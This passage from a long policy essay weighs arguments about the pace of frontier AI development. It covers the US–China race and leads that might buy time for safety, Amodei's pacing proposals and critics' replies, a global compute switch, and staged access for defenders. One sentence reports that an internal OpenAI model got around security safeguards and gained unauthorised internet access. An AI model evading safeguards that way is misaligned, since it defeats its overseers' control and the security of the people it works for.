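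Altman's change of position is less of a reversal than it looks, because the 2023 argument was for moving quickly before takeoff so that people could move slowly during it. Anyone who held that view and thought in 2026 that takeoff was beginning had a reason to slow down. His change does weaken the use of the overhang argument against slowing down at any time. Nobody has yet tested the argument's prediction of a jump after a long pause. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is too short for much hardware to accumulate.

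### Speed in general or speed in protective uses

One way to test each argument is to ask whether its benefits would arrive later if frontier development slowed while everything else continued. Cancer screening would hardly be delayed, since hospitals could keep installing software that already works. Faster trials and better funding would help people who need screening more than a stronger general-purpose model would.

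The software proofs and the HAWK result, by contrast, needed a model near the frontier. Developers can't easily speed up only the protective uses of such a dual-use skill, but they can choose who uses it first and how much computing power goes to defence. Existing models could probably write proofs for many more than 123 libraries if somebody paid for the work, which would bring protection sooner without a race.

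*The Returns to Science* makes a similar distinction about public spending. The alternative it considers is a programme that directs effort towards goals other than making science faster, rather than one that slows science down.

The growth argument is the only one of the four that supports faster progress in all technologies, and it does so only if waiting is more dangerous than haste. The sooner protective technology arrives, the less dangerous waiting becomes. If cleaner air, better disease surveillance and a safer nuclear balance cut state risk from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would reduce total risk if it lowered a 10% transition risk to below 9.1%, instead of below 8.2%. Advocates of differential technological development can therefore accept most of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning and still want slower progress at the frontier.

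The overhang argument supports steady progress over stopping and starting, but not necessarily the highest possible speed. Altman's position at the end of November 2026 was similarly mixed. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while asking for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

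For many of the cases he models, Bostrom also recommends moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer with a rival three months behind can pause for about three months before losing the lead. Under this plan, reaching the capability quickly is therefore useful only if the leader is far enough ahead to pause.

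## The argument that slowing down hands the lead to a rival

Many Americans who want to race China accept that haste is dangerous. They want a lead partly because it would give the leader time to pause. Their argument runs:

- Someone will build superintelligence, whatever any one country decides.
- It matters a great deal who builds it first.
- If one side holds back, the lead passes to another.
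- A responsible country with a large lead can spend part of it on safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who also co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, made the fullest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that a healthy lead for an alliance of democracies was the main, and perhaps only, hope of getting through the arrival of superintelligence safely. Dario Amodei made a similar proposal that October in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and to share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the dominance they had at the end of the Cold War.

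### Whether someone will build it anyway

Aschenbrenner expected China to make an enormous effort "if and when" its government took AI seriously enough. He thought China could already make adequate chips, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought it could steal the algorithms because American laboratories had such poor security. He was forecasting a race, and did not claim that China's government had joined one by 2024.

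*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such forecasts help to bring the race about. It draws on Nathan Sears, who studied why twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity and concluded that they had treated these threats mainly as matters of national defence. Some of the people spreading the idea of a race also had something to sell. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "America Must Win the AI War" the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

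A self-interested argument can still be correct, and China has since become a serious competitor. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, many Americans concluded from DeepSeek's R1 model that China could match the best American models. But strong commercial models are little evidence of whether China would go on to build superintelligence if the United States did not.

### Whether it matters who builds it

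Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If superintelligence produced a century of military progress in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He also fears that a dictator with obedient robot police could never be overthrown. He says he does not know which values are right, so he prefers political systems that can correct their mistakes.

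Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition already had its better weapons in the field, but a country with a better model would still have to design the weapons, build them and train people to use them. Aschenbrenner argues that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces before any factories were ready, so even a lead of a few months could be enough.

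An American victory might also endanger American democracy. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence can overpower foreign armies, the few people who control it can also overpower everyone else at home. A fast, secret project would give courts, legislators and voters little chance to prevent this. These institutions are a reason to prefer a democratic winner, but only if they keep working until the race is over.

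### How a lead could buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner thinks a country two months ahead would have no margin and would race on regardless of warning signs. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. Amodei similarly told the podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead on safety. It could stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. He preferred to rely on export controls where possible, because speeding up uses the time that the lead was meant to provide.

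Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful while the race is close. Late in the Cold War, each superpower had thousands of nuclear warheads, so secretly building a few more would have changed little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. Under that deal, China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

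A model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors gives this argument some support. In the model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader takes fewer risks the further ahead it is. But an American company two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and would lose that lead if it alone stopped for six months. American companies can use the national lead to reduce risk only if they slow down together.

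Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law could bind all the domestic laboratories, whereas nothing similar could bind China. Aschenbrenner expected the government to merge the leading laboratories into a single project, which would end the domestic race. He wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run in November 2026 was a small sacrifice of this kind.

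### Why a large lead may provoke a rival

Katzke and Futerman argue that the plan is self-defeating. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind it: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Such a government would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, especially if it thought it could keep the fighting limited.

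Rivals that are racing already realise what is at stake, and the leader could not hide its project from them because it needs too much power, equipment and staff. The leader would be safe from attack if its rivals still expected to win, but then the race would be close and it would have no time to spare. The long lead that Aschenbrenner considers safest is therefore the one most likely to start a war. He partly agrees, since he expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the beginning.

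Security creates a similar problem, because rivals who can steal the leader's work erase its lead, and rivals who can't have more reason to attack. A decisive advantage over every army and every other AI would probably also require a very sudden leap in capability, which would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the resulting AI.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, if the payoffs are read in the order that fits their argument, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has the higher expected payoff when 10*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 11%. They therefore think that even very imperfect inspections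 could sustain an agreement.

That conclusion depends heavily on the value of 0 given to being left behind. A government that believes its rival would gain complete dominance may consider that outcome far worse than racing. If it sets the value at −50, it should hold back only when it is at least 86% sure that its rival will too. The same difficulty arises in another of the paper's examples, where the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Leaving aside the danger of war, inspections would change that decision only if they brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

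The trust dilemma also requires both governments to believe that superintelligence is dangerous to its owner. A government that expects to control it easily would race even if it were certain the other would not.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a different kind of stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which appeared less than two months after Wang's advertisement. They think rivals will sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, starting with spying and cyberattacks and moving to strikes on data centres if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think fear of sabotage could deter every state from trying. They suggest building data centres far from cities and making clear which actions would lead to which responses, to make sabotage less likely to lead to war.

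Researchers at RAND questioned the nuclear comparison soon afterwards. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, whereas under this scheme a country would attack first, in response to research. The attacker would also have to recognise when that research had gone too far. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, could estimate only very roughly how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so its government might strike too early or too late. Bombing a data centre would leave the algorithms intact, so the project could resume elsewhere.

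Nobody has tested either account. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to military conflict, but the players had nothing at stake. Both accounts do identify the risk that a rival might respond to a large lead with something other than research, which arguments for such a lead tend to omit.

### How far ahead the United States is

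The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That average is longer than Aschenbrenner's two months and far shorter than his two years. Spending six months on safety, as Amodei suggested in 2025, would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead.

The estimate covers only published models. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap may be larger. *America First* starts from the view that only one country can produce a frontier model. This is compatible with a seven-month gap, because a developer can follow closely for years without ever taking the lead.

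The American lead in computing power is easier to explain than the lead in models, because the best chips come from American and allied companies and the United States restricts their export. Anthropic calls the democracies' advantage in computing power "substantial". Its policy executive Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and chip makers have an interest in the opposite one. Nvidia argues that restrictions send Chinese customers to Huawei, which helps Huawei improve. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest.

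Chinese developers could get around some of the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

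That describes the worst case for one company. The rule was barely two weeks old in early December, too new to have a measurable effect on models. If the rule did halve the speed of Chinese progress while American progress continued as before, a seven-month gap would grow to 13 months after a year. The gap would take nearly three years to reach the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted.

### Slowing down alone

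Amodei has changed his mind about how urgently the leader should slow down, but not about who should lead. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the United States and China would race by default, and that only truly compelling evidence of danger might change this. He advised people who wanted a pause to find that evidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still favoured limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger. Later that year he wrote that the policies he had been requesting, such as transparency laws and export controls, were not enough, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

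By September, Amodei wanted to slow frontier AI development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he hoped to gain a year or two for safety research without giving up the American lead. He proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, provided that the parties took the difficulty of verification seriously. He treats China's response as the hardest dilemma in pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

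In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that a year or two of slower development is far too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on safety research. Since the American lead is "nowhere near that long", he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

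Neither Amodei nor Lifland would let China win. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs, and neither has strong evidence on that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs. Lifland's estimate that safety research needs "many years" is also a judgement about work that nobody has done yet.

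A rough calculation shows why the length of a slowdown matters. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and would reach a dangerous level of capability in two years at full speed. At the same speed, China would need 31 months. If the United States takes an extra year, it arrives after 36 months and stays ahead only if China moves at less than about 86% (31/36) of full speed.

| Extra time the United States takes | Fastest Chinese progress that leaves the United States level or ahead |
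|---|---|
| 7 months | 100% of full American speed |
| 1 year | 86% |
| 2 years | 65% |
| 5 years | 37% |
| 10 years | 22% |

Amodei's delay of a year or two would require China to slow somewhat, which export controls might achieve. Lifland's delay of many years would require China to slow to a fraction of its present speed. Export controls alone are unlikely to achieve that, so his conclusion that such a delay needs a deal follows from his premise.

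The calculation assumes that Chinese speed does not depend on American speed. To the extent that Chinese developers copy American discoveries or train on American models' answers, an American slowdown would slow them too. This strengthens the case in *America First* for asking whether the United States could pace AI alone. But an American slowdown could also speed China up, because a government that saw its rival pause might spend more in the hope of overtaking it. So a long enough delay by one side does give another the lead, but a delay of several months need not.

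### What governments and companies have agreed

Building a lead can make a deal harder to reach. Amodei wants both export controls and cooperation with China. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser objected that China was unlikely to negotiate with people who called it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The study did not cover political leaders, and the two governments have begun to talk.

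After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the governments to use the dialogue to discuss slower development, define urgent safety concerns and share research.

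Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

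The White House Accord is more specific and now has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six signatories have until 31 December to set up safety teams and hire auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. But the accord does not bind any Chinese companies.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on 30 November that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office published the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, but as of early December the compact was only a British proposal.

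| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies have signed; voluntary | Whether each has an auditor and a safety team |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The United States has announced them | Whether meetings take place, but not whether either side reports every incident |
| Human part in military decisions | Bessent has described an oral agreement | Nothing, without a text |
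| "Joint guardrails" | Trump has said they are needed | Nothing, without details |
| Manchester Compact | Britain plans to seek it in 2027 | Nothing yet |

None of these measures limits how fast anyone develops AI. An agreement that did would face what political scientists call the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but a country will refuse them if they might also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that this trade-off probably rules out a treaty on AI in general, because AI's civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy.

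They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone. Satellites can spot the huge data centres that superintelligence would need, and whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips could add evidence. They accept that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing power. They also expect a superintelligence project to be separate from ordinary commercial AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when AI companies use their commercial models to speed up their research.

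A satellite image can show that a data centre exists, but not how fast the software inside it is improving. METR needed interviews and confidential data to estimate this rate at Anthropic. Verifying a limit on the pace of research would require China and the United States to give each other's inspectors similar access. Inspectors would need less access to verify a complete halt to very large training runs, since they would mainly need to know whether the biggest clusters were training anything. The pacing that Amodei prefers may therefore be harder for rival countries to verify than a pause.

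## Pacing, early access for defenders and investment in resilience

A pause and a slower pace are both meant to let protection catch up. In the earlier calculation of unanswered capabilities, *r* × *L*, four new capabilities a year and a six-month wait leave two unanswered at a time. Pacing lowers *r*, so halving the speed of progress leaves one. Staged access lets defenders start work before attackers have the capability, so a three-month head start also leaves one. Resilience can shorten the wait or reduce the damage each unanswered capability does.

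### Amodei's plan for pacing

Dario Amodei made milder proposals before he came to support pacing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared politicians facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he asked for mandatory tests of advanced models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Such tests might stop a dangerous model, but they would not limit how fast models improve.

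In September Amodei gave two reasons for going further. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason was the July incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

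1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without government support.
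3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by the end of November it had begun working with such evaluators. That month Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers based on five principles, which Lifland quotes at length:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
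2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. The government blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

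Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train a model. An agency could stop a company from creating a model at all, even if the danger was not imminent.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes three ways to slow frontier AI development and thinks a lasting system would use them in sequence. A government can limit resources such as computing power, make developers meet a safety standard before they continue, or restrict how much progress they may make in a given period. Amodei's fifth principle is a safety standard, and his waiting period is a limit on the rate of progress. In September he had also considered limiting companies' computing power for capabilities research. According to Parekh, he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer.

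Lifland prefers limits on computing power. An agency can count chips, but to apply Amodei's threshold it has to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its abilities. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, though he would still rather have the government make them than the companies. But Leicht thinks limits on computing power would be fairly easy to game. For example, a company might record research experiments as work for customers.

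### How much time the measures gain

Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Dozens of technical staff have moved from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model that advances the frontier can help to make later ones more capable.

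In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week postponement "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a measure of its commercial cost. Lifland and his colleagues modeled its effect on AI progress and estimate that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. They think this is a slight underestimate.

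In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the wait would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, from a model of events that have not happened.

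A waiting period has an unusual property, which a simple calculation brings out. Suppose developers need the help of each generation of models to build the next. The wait then adds a fixed number of days to every generation, so it matters more as the work speeds up:

| Time to build a generation | Increase from a 14-day wait | Increase from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4% | 21% |
| Three months | 16% | 83% |
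| One month | 47% | 250% |

These increases are overestimates, because researchers could use the previous model while they waited. But the rule is attractive to anyone who is unsure whether AI will soon improve itself very quickly. It has little effect if AI does not, but if AI does, a 75-day wait limits it to fewer than five generations a year.

The weak point in Amodei's wording is the phrase "significantly more capable", which might let a company release a long series of slightly better models without ever triggering the rule. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. Lifland's estimates rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every improvement, however small.

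Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the pause, according to Ortutay. This counts a little against the idea that markets force companies to race. The evidence is weak because one day's price has many causes. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours of an encryption breakthrough at the company had spread over the preceding weekend. The rise is also a poor guide to how many customers Anthropic would lose if it waited for a year.

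### Who should set the pace

David Sacks, the former Trump administration official, does not think companies need a new law to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability to discipline developers and opposes requiring them to get approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

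Events since September partly support Sacks, because Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down without a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. But Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait while asking for a law that would impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave similarly, accepting a short delay alone but a longer one only if its rivals had to accept it too. A company that wanted credit for a rule it did not expect Congress to pass might also do so.

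Liability is less of an alternative than Sacks suggests. The European Union's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with AI legislation. He rejects only the view that liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that companies should not police themselves. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. He also notes that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic.

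Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose large fines. A company that invites evaluators can withdraw their access. Pay is also a problem, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

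The November principles answer part of this, because they would make evaluators compulsory and give the government power to act on what it learns. They do not settle who would pay the evaluators. There is also some reason to doubt how hard Anthropic will push. A draft federal bill that leaked in October, after the company had shared it with a few congressional offices, contained none of the pacing proposals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that some ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language. Mowshowitz thought offering Congress such a draft as late as September was a very bad sign.

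Mowshowitz has a more basic complaint about Amodei's "race to the top". Amodei says good practices spread largely through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a safety standard he considers far too low. Since Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can set an example, Mowshowitz sees little reason for Anthropic to lead.

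*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that the pace of frontier AI development be set by an assembly of citizens who represent humanity's diversity and are independent of companies and governments. The assembly would have no commercial interest in the decision, but it would need governments to enforce what it decided.

Leicht offers accelerationists a reason to accept pacing. He expects that fast progress or a serious incident will eventually frighten politicians into action, and that without a careful method ready, they will resort to a crude one, such as closing a laboratory or banning new models. A moderate limit on the pace of development could leave the industry freer than measures adopted in a panic. He adds that people can support pacing without supporting detailed safety rules, because defenders who have time to adjust may need less help from regulators.

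### A switch for the world's computing power

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin suggests that the world prepare the ability to slow AI sharply in an emergency by reducing available computing power 90 to 99% for one or two years. He would turn to this only if legal liability proved too weak.

In one version, every industrial-scale AI chip would contain a control that stops it from working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, give new approval each week. The approval would apply to all chips or none, so the bodies could not keep one country's machines running while stopping everyone else's. This responds to Buterin's own worry that armed forces would demand an exemption from any treaty on AI hardware.

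If the world's computing power doubles every year, a 90% cut takes it back about three years and four months, and a 99% cut takes it back more than six and a half years. AI itself would not go back that far, because developers would keep their algorithms and trained models, but they would have much less computing power to run them or test new ideas.

A two-year cut in computing power that treated all chips alike would take most AI capacity from everyone, including hospitals that use AI to read scans and software companies that use it to find flaws. It would slow protective work as well as dangerous work, so its benefit would depend on what people could do in those two years without much AI. Buterin thinks they could do a great deal, since people in an emergency may achieve more in a year than they do in many years of complacency.

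Cheating is a further problem, and deeper cuts make it worse. Suppose someone secretly keeps 2% of the world's former computing power running. After a 90% cut, the cheater has a fifth as much as everyone else combined, and after a 99% cut, twice as much. A measure meant to prevent a disaster could then create a dominant actor. The obvious way to cheat would be to use chips that companies bought before the controls existed, so a government that wanted this option in 2030 would have to start changing the hardware well before then.

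### Giving defenders the model first

Under staged access, a developer gives a new model to selected defenders but withholds it from the public, so that the defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. This uses Toner's adaptation buffer, the interval before a capability becomes widely available, and does not require anyone to slow research.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest example of early access for defenders. When the company launched it in April 2026, it promised partners up to $100 million in usage of its Mythos model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. The partners could search their own products and shared software for flaws. The funding favored finding flaws over repairing them, and it later became obvious that the model could find them far faster than volunteers could repair them. At the average pace since April,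 fixing the remaining flaws Anthropic had counted in open-source projects would take more than four years, and open-weight models are likely to catch up with Mythos long before then.

The value of a head start therefore depends on what defenders repair before it ends. Leicht warns that defenders may still be reeling from Mythos when an open-source equivalent appears. Paying maintainers or lending them engineers might do more for safety at this point than giving them better tools for finding flaws.

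Admitting more defenders also increases the risk that a spy will steal the model or a dishonest employee will misuse it. To use an invented figure, if each partner had a 0.5% chance of letting this happen during the head start, the chance of at least one failure would be 22% with 50 partners and 92% with 500. A developer might therefore prefer a short list of large, well-protected companies, even though they need help least.

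The partners that Anthropic named at the launch included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and all were based in the United States. People elsewhere benefit when such companies fix products used worldwide. A clinic in Kenya that runs Microsoft software gets the same patches as one in Ohio, provided someone installs them. But Microsoft will not search for flaws in a tax authority's own database or a local bank's payment system. Only an organisation with access to the model can do that, and attackers will be able to search those systems as soon as they have an equivalent model.

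Poorer countries start from a weaker position. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, 15% of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America. A programme that protects the best-defended systems first may push attackers towards these countries, because criminals tend to choose easier targets. Developers could reduce this effect by giving national cybersecurity agencies there early access, along with staff or money to use it.

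Events in June 2026 gave another reason to be cautious about relying on early access. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

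The withdrawal lasted 19 days, which is long enough to matter to a bank that relies on one model to search for flaws every day. A foreign government has more to fear, since it has no vote in the United States and cannot compel an American company to restore the service. It might reasonably prefer a somewhat weaker open-weight model that it can run on its own computers and that nobody can withdraw, but attackers can run the same model. The more often Washington interrupts access, the stronger the demand will be for open-weight releases, which end defenders' head start.

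Staged access also gives a private company unusual power. Anthropic influences which banks and software makers are safest by choosing who receives a model early, and the government can overrule its choices with little public explanation. If early access became a large advantage, the chosen companies might get far ahead of their competitors, and staged access would then concentrate power even as it reduced misuse.

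### Protecting the targets

Buterin's d/acc programme tries to avoid that price. It favours protection that people can use without relying on one company or government. *My techno-optimism* divides such protection into four kinds:

- Protection against large physical threats includes sturdier infrastructure, local power supplies and satellite internet, which can keep working after an attack on a cable or power station.
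- Protection against small physical threats, mainly disease, includes cleaner air, rapid tests and vaccines.
- Cyberdefence protects computers in cases where reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is.
- Information defence helps people to judge what is true when they may not agree on who is misleading them.

Information defence is the hardest kind to provide without a central authority. One of Buterin's examples is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, so neither the company nor a single faction decides what to correct. But this requirement can leave a false claim uncorrected when opinion is badly divided.

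Buterin prefers decentralised protection partly for political reasons. He argues that communities that can easily defend themselves have less need for a powerful ruler, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. This is why he would rather protect potential victims than hunt for attackers. A government has to watch everyone to find every possible attacker, but an air filter in a school works without anyone knowing who might release a virus.

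Daniel Kokotajlo's reply, that societies catch murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour, is stronger for some targets than for others. Once a developer has removed a flaw from a program, every new copy is free of it at no extra cost. Air filters have to be bought for each room, but they protect against many diseases and other kinds of pollution. Body armour is expensive, uncomfortable and useless against most dangers. The comparison therefore suggests using protective measures where they are cheap or have other benefits, and some policing elsewhere, such as screening orders for DNA. Kokotajlo's own concern was superintelligence, which could look for gaps in any set of defences. Buterin's measures might slow it down, but it could succeed even if they failed in only a few places.

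Michael Nielsen's doubts about sorting technologies extend beyond the missile shield to alignment research. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that practical alignment work speeds up AI development because it makes models more useful to customers, more attractive to investors and more acceptable to governments. Alignment is about as clear a case of protective research as there is, so if funding it also draws money into the race, a donor cannot tell from a project's description alone whether it is defensive.

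d/acc can still be useful, because some technologies are much easier to classify as offensive or defensive. It is hard to see, for example, how an air filter would help anyone start a pandemic. Classification gets harder as technologies become more general, so a d/acc fund could be fairly confident about filters and backup power, less confident about tools that find software flaws, and least confident about more capable AI. When a technology is not clearly offensive or defensive, the fund could also consider who will get it and in what order, as in staged access.

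### If adoption sets the pace

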